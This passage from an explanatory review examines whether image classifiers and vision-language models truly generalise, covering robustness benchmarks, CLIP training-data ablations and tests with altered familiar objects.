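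The networks seem to have learned features that survive one particular kind of noise. If they had learned to find a wheel behind noise in general, the type of noise should have mattered little. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), suggests that networks may treat noise as part of an object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of the picture. This explanation would fit the local-feature view, though the experiments did not test it directly. Some transfer is possible, since training on Stylized-ImageNet made a network more resistant to noise absent from its training.

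### ImageNet-C and familiar corruptions

The standard test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by altering ImageNet's test photographs. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation. Each comes in five severities. For each type c, the benchmark adds up a network's errors E over the severities s and divides by AlexNet's total:

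CE_c = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Suppose a network's errors in fog are 20%, 35%, 50%, 60% and 75%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 75%, 85%, 88% and 92%. The totals are 240 and 400, so the network's corruption error for fog is 0.6, usually written as 60. The overall score is the average of this figure over the 15 corruption types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps fog, which often hides the object, from counting for more than a change in brightness.

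AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 does better, but it also makes fewer errors on clean photographs. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the increase in error from clean to corrupted photographs, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNets.

Augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training images, makes ImageNet-C scores harder to interpret. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the benchmark's 15 corruptions but allowed other distortions, some of which closely resemble the excluded ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some augmentations improved ImageNet-C scores only because they resembled its corruptions. Like the noise experiments, such gains may therefore show only that networks can handle the kinds of distortion they were trained on.

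Training on web images adds to the problem, because LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, already contains blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions, each in five strengths, that are so artificial that they should be rare even in LAION. Measured by CLIP's embeddings, the distance from LAION is about 70 for the new images, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C.

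The table gives accuracy on 16 categories, averaged over the five strengths. EVA is a large ViT, and the version tested here had the highest overall score of the networks listed in the study. The 19 people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. Each saw only two of the distortions, so the best-person column combines the top scorers on each distortion.

| Distortion | EVA | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
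|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small photographs | 48.8% | 42.8% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Redrawn in vertical lines | 53.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 70.8% | 65.1% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 97.2% | 80.1% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Covered with patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
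| All six | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

EVA's lead over the best person comes entirely from the checkerboard and the two kinds of covering. The covering patches hide between 66% and 92% of the object on average. Li and colleagues suspect that some networks succeed by using the background still visible, so high scores on those images may partly reflect shortcuts.

Familiarity with the distortions still has a large effect. When Li and colleagues further trained another web-trained ViT on the six distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. The distorted images therefore contain much more usable information than networks normally extract, and LAION-C still left considerable room for improvement in 2025. It left much more than ImageNet-C, where the scores of web-trained networks had levelled off and fell little even at high severities.

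### A second ImageNet test set

Accuracy can also fall on unaltered photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes a new test set of 10,000 images, called ImageNetV2, which researchers built by repeating the process used for ImageNet's original test set. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and paid online workers to select those that showed each category. Networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set.

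One suspect was the test set's long use. Researchers don't train on the test images, but they keep design changes that raise the score on them, and over the years this could fit networks to those particular pictures. Newer networks should then have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. In fact they improved slightly more. The relationship was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2

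with both accuracies in percentage points. The ranking of the networks also hardly changed. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and one of the best networks of the time fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. This is good evidence that progress on ImageNet did not come from memorising its test set, though it cannot exclude an effect that inflated every network's score equally.

The drop depended heavily on which photographs the researchers kept, even though every version of the test set contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who had selected it as an example of its category. This share averaged 73% in ImageNetV2. In a version where it averaged 85%, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on average, and in one where it averaged 93%, accuracy rose by 2.1 points.

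Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the selection shares were misleading. A share based on few workers is noisy, so two sets of images can appear equally clear when one is harder. After they remeasured the shares and corrected for the bias, about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop on ImageNetV2 was therefore probably due to harder images, so it is weak evidence of how networks handle a truly different setting.

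### Unusual settings and drawings

ObjectNet, which is used only for testing, makes a larger change by showing household objects in varied rooms, positions and orientations. It has 18,574 images in the 113 categories it shares with ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). When ObjectNet appeared, leading networks were about 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet.

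Part of this drop came from the surroundings. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, reports that networks did around 20% to 30% better when given only the region containing the object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that ImageNet photographs are less cluttered, so the networks had little training in picking one object out of many. Isolating the object did not close the whole gap, and the rest could come from odd angles, dim light, partly hidden objects or unfamiliar designs. ObjectNet changes all of these together, so we can't tell from its results which change caused a failure.

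Other collections change the style of the images or select difficult ones. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, in which the object's usual surface is often missing but its shape and parts remain. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Researchers still use both to compare networks, as in *STAMP* (2026). Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A, so many of the ImageNet-A pictures were hard mainly for networks like ResNet-50.

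### Effective robustness

A network that does better on ObjectNet may simply be better at everything. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test set

Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy predicted by a line fitted to standard networks. The ImageNetV2 formula approximates this line well. It predicts that a network with 80% ordinary accuracy should score 1.11 · 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new images, so if the network scores 70%, its effective robustness is 1.4 points. A second network with 75% ordinary accuracy should score about 63%, so if it scores 67%, its effective robustness is about 4 points, even though it is less accurate than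 the first network on both sets of images.

Taori and colleagues applied this measure to 204 networks. Most methods meant to make networks robust produced little or no effective robustness on new, unaltered photographs. Resistance to image corruption correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and resistance to adversarial changes was unrelated to it (−0.05).

Training on much larger and more varied collections was the main exception, but it did not help reliably. On ImageNetV2, one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points, while another trained on 11,000 categories of ImageNet had 2.1 points. Web-trained networks such as CLIP later did much better on these older benchmarks, but this could be because they generalise better or because their training images resemble the test images.

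The result was different on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same network without adversarial training. Both figures matter because a network can gain effective robustness merely by becoming less accurate on ordinary images. On neighbouring video frames, for example, adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than expected, but adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones.

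The accuracies from 2019 and 2020 are a poor guide to current networks. In 2025, Li and colleagues described scores on ImageNet-era tests of unfamiliar images as saturating. The evidence for this is clearest for ImageNet-C and less direct for ObjectNet. There appear to be no comparable public results for the leading vision-language models of 2026 on ImageNet-C, LAION-C, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or ImageNet-R.

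### Familiar objects from unfamiliar angles

Photographs usually show a bus upright and from the front or side. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested image recognition from unusual views, using 3D models of 30 objects from street scenes. The CNN Inception-v3 recognised 83.2% of images showing the objects in ordinary views. When the researchers rotated each object at random and placed it at a random position and distance, the network was right for a median of only 3.1% of images per object.

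The figure is this low partly because many of the objects were also far from the camera and so looked small. But a turn of about 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to change a correct label. Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, a ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4%. Adding the difficult poses to the training images did not help much with other objects of the same category. A network that had learned what a bus looks like from every side should have been able to recognise a different bus in those poses, so this result fits the template view better than the parts-and-objects view.

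CLIP models have a similar weakness. *Objaverse* (2022) tested them on digital 3D objects, each viewed from 12 random directions. The CLIP models often recognised an object from at least one direction, but were much less accurate from a typical one.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people as well as networks, which these studies had not done. They showed 51 objects upright and in unusual poses, against a plain background, and asked people and networks to choose between two labels. Some people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and others for 150, followed by a noise pattern. Both groups later saw the pictures again with no time limit.

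| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The test was somewhat unfair to networks, because another network, EfficientNet, had already failed to recognise nearly half of the unusual poses. But even on the poses EfficientNet had recognised, the five vision networks averaged only 80.0%, while people with no time limit were nearly perfect. More training images were not enough to close the gap. The best of the five was trained on 3.6 billion images and scored 70.1% across all the unusual poses.

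People evidently use the extra time, which averaged two seconds. They may gather more evidence, or signals may pass back and forth between brain areas, a process the noise pattern would interrupt. A standard vision network makes a single pass through its layers, so it gains nothing from more viewing time. But an AI system can nearly solve this test, as Gemini did in 2024.

### Learning from several views

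Training on single photographs may be part of the problem. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) studied VGGT, a transformer trained on sets of images showing the same scene from different places. It learns to predict where each camera was and how far away each visible point is, and its design includes no knowledge of geometry or objects.

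The test shows three pictures, two of one object from different angles and one of a different object, and the task is to find the odd one out. Some objects are chairs and tables, and others are abstract shapes with no name. VGGT received no training on the task. The researchers gave it the pictures in pairs and used the confidence score it produces for its depth estimates. This score should be high when points in one picture match points in the other. They took the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence as its answer.

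On a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that could be random variation. DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5%. VGGT's training on several views may not explain the whole gap between the two networks, because VGGT also processed both pictures together, whereas the researchers compared DINOv2's embeddings of separate pictures. Three other networks trained on several views did not reach the human level.

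In VGGT's middle layers, attention from a point on a chair in one picture tended to go to the same point on the chair in the other picture. This suggests that the network compares the two objects part by part, even when it has no name for them, which resembles the parts-and-objects view more than a lookup of stored views. However, Bonnen and colleagues checked the attention patterns only by eye. The task also involves matching shapes rather than naming them, so the result does not show that VGGT would recognise an overturned chair as a chair.

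### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Equal accuracy can hide very different methods. Wichmann and Geirhos therefore recommend a stricter test, which is whether a network finds the same individual images difficult as people do. The usual measure, error consistency, corrects for chance with the same formula as Fleiss' kappa, but here two observers agree on an image if they are either both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

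P₀ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two observers who are each right on 80% of images would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of them by chance. If they agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

On LAION-C, agreement between networks and people did not go much above 0.4, even for networks that were more accurate than people. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks have improved without becoming more human-like. Reznik and colleagues similarly argue in their work on adversarially robust networks that only direct comparison with people can show that a network categorises images as people do.

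People and networks also made different kinds of errors in the 2018 experiments. As noise increased, people's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories, while each network's answers became concentrated in a few. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle".

When objects were shown in unusual poses, people who saw each image for only 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the vision networks but made different mistakes. The poses that EfficientNet had misclassified were also harder for the other vision networks, which averaged 54.2% accuracy on them, but were no harder for people. Every network mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, which has an outline like a lampshade's but can be identified by its surface pattern. Ollikka and colleagues infer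 from such cases that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail, but they did not vary the two separately.

VGGT resembles people more closely. When Bonnen and colleagues grouped the trials by VGGT's confidence, human accuracy rose from 63.0% in the least confident group to 92.5% in the most confident. People also took about a second longer on trials that VGGT could solve only in its later layers. After the researchers controlled for confidence, layers and response times were only weakly correlated on individual trials (0.16). They caution that the same trials may be hard for people and VGGT even if the two solve them differently, particularly since people move their eyes between the pictures and VGGT does not.

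## Whether web-scale training brings generalisation or wider coverage

Networks trained on hundreds of millions of web images do far better on sketches, paintings and oddly placed objects than networks trained on ImageNet. Either their features carry over to unfamiliar images, or their training data already included many images like these.

### How CLIP learns

Most experiments on this question use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web images and the text that accompanied them. One network turns each image into an embedding, and another turns each text into an embedding of the same length. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity of image i and text j, which is the dot product of their embeddings divided by the embeddings' lengths. For each image in a batch, training reduces

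lossᵢ = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar scores. Suppose a batch has two texts, τ is 0.05, and an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own text and 0.2 to the other. The fraction is then e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), or about 0.88. Training pushes it towards 1 by moving matching pairs together and other pairs apart, and does the same for each text against all the images.

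CLIP classifies a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with the embeddings of texts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", then picking the closest text. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories.

CLIP's accuracy falls by about 6 percentage points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 points for most networks trained on ImageNet. It also has high effective robustness (accuracy beyond what its ImageNet score predicts) on sketches, other renditions and ObjectNet.

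### Captions or images

CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which could explain this gain. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text in classification, and the loss function. Earlier work had made the number of images an unlikely cause, because it found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a network's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

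"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of text using 463,622 ImageNet training photographs and their original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. Two networks were trained on these photographs, one with the text, as in CLIP, and the other with category labels. Both had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to CLIP. When the first network's training started with CLIP's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, its accuracy rose but its effective robustness did not.

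They then tested whether a network could be robust without a language model, using a varied collection of 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP-style training does produce robust networks. They first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to match altered copies of the same picture. To teach it categories, they searched the captions for category names and used the 1.7 million images with exactly one match, taking the labels from the captions. This network was 35.7% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for one trained in the CLIP way, and its effective robustness was similar.

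The wording of the prompts used for classification did not explain CLIP's gain in effective robustness either. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making CLIP less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with losses like CLIP's gained little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kind of images it was trained on. Text helps indirectly, because it lets researchers use a wide range of images without labelling them by hand. But this conclusion doesn't settle whether CLIP succeeds through generalisation or wider coverage, because a varied collection could teach a network more general features and is also more likely to contain pictures like those in the tests.

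### Removing the most similar images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility by removing such pictures. They used the web images in LAION and measured how similar two pictures were by comparing their embeddings in an existing CLIP model. LAION contained near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet categories, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04% of them.

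CLIP recognised about 35% of the sketches that had no close match in LAION, but up to 69% of those with a copy there. This comparison alone can't show that the matches caused the difference, because common objects drawn in a common style may be easier to recognise anyway.

The researchers therefore trained new CLIP models on a version of LAION that was no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet was. For each test picture t, they found the similarity of its closest match in ImageNet's training set,

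m(t) = max over ImageNet images z of s(t, z)

and removed every web image x for which s(t, x) > m(t). If the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they removed all web images with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. They began with about 201 million images, including ImageNet itself, and removed 8.3 million on account of ImageNet-Sketch.

Removing the most similar images from the training data reduced CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score about 14%. The most similar images therefore accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's roughly 36-point advantage over such a network. On ObjectNet, removing the 266,000 most similar images left accuracy almost unchanged at about 44%.

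This is strong evidence against the idea that CLIP recognises sketches mainly by finding a close match among its training images, but it doesn't rule out comparison with many less similar ones. The researchers also made much larger cuts, of 50 million to 150 million images. Removing the images most similar to the test set lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number at random, while removing the least similar did little harm. They also found a set of 100 million images that trained CLIP about as well as the full collection, so a large part of the collection contributed little to accuracy on these tests.

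### Removing a whole style

If a filter removes only the training images that closely resemble test sketches, the remaining sketches of dogs can still teach a network how people draw dogs. Sketches of cats and chairs can also teach it to interpret line drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore removed all drawings, paintings and other renditions from the training data.

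They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by whether the image preserved fine texture. They used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the unlabelled images, and kept an image only when the classifier was very confident. This produced collections of 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles.

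They then trained CLIP models from scratch on three collections of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five cleaned sets of photographs and seven cleaned sets of renditions.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

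CLIP's accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when its training set contained none. The drop was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs did not reduce it. A generally poorer training set can't explain the drop either, because the network trained only on photographs was the best of the three at recognising photographs.

However, 17.8% is far above guessing, since the tests have hundreds of categories. The network must have learned something from photographs that also works on drawings, unless the few renditions the classifier missed explain the whole score. In another experiment, networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. They apparently reused some of what they had learned from photographs.

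Removing renditions also did not change CLIP's gain on unusual photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the network trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as one trained on all kinds of web images. Wider coverage could still explain this gain, since web photographs show objects in many more rooms and positions than ImageNet does. To test this, researchers would have to remove photographs of objects in unusual positions, such as overturned chairs, as thoroughly as they removed drawings, which would be much harder.

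### Why the two experiments disagree

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to the training set from 2023, they found that at least 6.4% of it, or more than 11 million images, still consisted of renditions. The 2023 experiment had therefore removed only the drawings closest to the test pictures, and CLIP still did well without them. When the 2024 experiment removed all the drawings, CLIP did much worse.

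The 2023 result is the bigger problem for the strong template view. If CLIP compared each sketch with a few stored examples, removing the best matches should have lowered its accuracy towards 14%. But the 2024 result is evidence against the claim that web-scale training gives a network features that work in any style. CLIP seems to learn to recognise drawings by training on drawings in general, and can then recognise ones unlike any particular drawing it was trained on. A classifier that averaged over thousands of loosely similar stored drawings could do the same, so neither experiment rules out every kind of comparison with examples.

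### Common and rare concepts

Coverage also varies from one object to another. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) related a model's accuracy on each concept, such as a kind of animal or vehicle, to the number of times the concept appeared in the training data. The relationship was roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of appearances, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in n then adds the same number of percentage points. If going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds 5 points, the next 5 points take another 90,000 examples. Models did much worse on concepts that never appeared in their training data than on common ones.

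We would expect this trend if web-scale training works largely by covering more of the world, since a network with fully general features for animals should need only a few pictures to learn a new one. But a network could also need many pictures to learn which features distinguish one animal from another, so the trend does not show that it stores the examples. The trend suggests that a high average score can hide poor performance on rare objects, where memorisation also matters most.

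### Familiar objects in new combinations

If a network has learned objects and materials separately, it should recognise a familiar object in an unfamiliar material. In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language models on such combinations. They used image generators to make pictures of ordinary objects and then edited them, for example by giving a ceramic mug a furry surface. For both the original and the edited picture, the models had to say whether they could see the usual material and whether they could see the new one. A model got credit only if all four answers were right, which would happen about 6% of the time by guessing.

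The models were right in 28% to 52% of cases. They scored 0% to 10% in a similar test that replaced a familiar object with an unexpected one, such as a laboratory's microscope with a toaster. People had checked that the edits were visible and that the questions had clear answers.

These scores exaggerate how often models fail on unusual pictures, because the researchers screened out candidates that one of the six, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered correctly. We also don't know whether the combinations were new to the models. The web has many photographs of the artist Meret Oppenheim's fur-covered teacup, for instance. A stricter test would train a network on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, but no sketches of dogs, and then test it on sketched dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open in 2023 whether a network could pass such a test. The later finding that photographs reduce the number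 of renditions a network needs suggests that it would have some success.

### Animals with an extra leg

Another way to test whether a model relies on the image or on memory is to change one detail of something familiar. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of three-legged birds, five-legged mammals, four-striped Adidas logos and chessboards with a missing piece. They also altered flags, game boards and optical illusions, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

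Five leading models of the time answered every question about the original familiar images correctly. On the altered images and the patterned grids, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and about 76% of their answers matched the usual version or the surrounding pattern. They counted the animals' legs correctly only 2.12% of the time, although people could do so almost perfectly after two seconds. GPT-5, released later, averaged 30.72%, with 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on legs.

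If a model labels a five-legged dog as a dog but gives the number of legs as four, its classification is correct and only its description of the parts is wrong. This error shows that correct answers about ordinary dogs are weak evidence that a model has counted their legs. The answer "four" could come from a general fact about dogs, learned from text or from many pictures, so it doesn't require a stored photograph of a particular dog.

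Newer models still make these mistakes. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of original and altered pictures, with four possible answers for each question. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the originals to 49.5% on the altered versions, while people's fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on the originals and 47.5% on the altered versions. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B did best on the altered pictures, with 64.6%. In about three-quarters of the errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. They were much more likely to give it when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

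Scores were lower in other tests. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 15.1% of altered images and gave the usual number in 84.5%. Lan and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, which scored 14% to 26% on pictures with an altered number of parts. These pictures were again chosen partly by using Gemini's failures. The figures are not directly comparable because the pictures and question formats differ.

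The leading models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, appear to have no public results on these tests. *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, reports clear progress by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on other image tasks, but that progress may not carry over to altered familiar objects.

### Whether vision or language is at fault

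A vision-language model could miss an animal's fifth leg because its image network does not detect the leg, or because its language model does not use that information. Vo and colleagues tested a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, by training a simple classifier to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using the image network's output. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and its answer was "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

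Vo and colleagues concluded that the language model overrides what the image network detects. But a simple classifier trained on the language model's last layer was still 89.1% accurate, so most of the information was still there and the model did not use it. The classifiers may also have had an easier task, because they learned from thousands of pictures made in the same way as the test pictures and could have used traces of the editing instead of the legs. The complete model was also only 65.5% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, where there was no familiar answer to bias it, so part of its problem was with counting.

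The image of a parrot can trigger the familiar number even when the question doesn't name the bird. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy hardly changed. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images had been altered. Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy by 3.8 points in the four models tested. Models that answered wrongly also attended less to the relevant parts, and artificially increasing this attention reduced the errors.

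Examples can help much more. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that a few worked examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, a large open model, by 27.2% on pictures that conflict with expectations, while accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Since a few examples are unlikely to give a model new visual abilities, it must already have had much of the ability it needed. The method worked poorly where that ability was weak, and it does not help every model. In Vo and colleagues' experiments, two examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on animal legs from 9.5% to 25.3%, but OpenAI's o4-mini gained less than 2 points, and its responses sometimes stated that the labels in the examples were wrong.

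Vision does seem to be the limit in one study of medical images. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers erased visible signs of disease from medical images, and nine frontier models still reported 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased findings. Training a smaller model on altered images reduced its figure to 9.6%. The researchers searched this model's internal activity for visual information it had failed to use and found none, so its remaining errors probably came from what its image network could not detect. That network had stayed fixed during training. The nine larger models may fail for other reasons.
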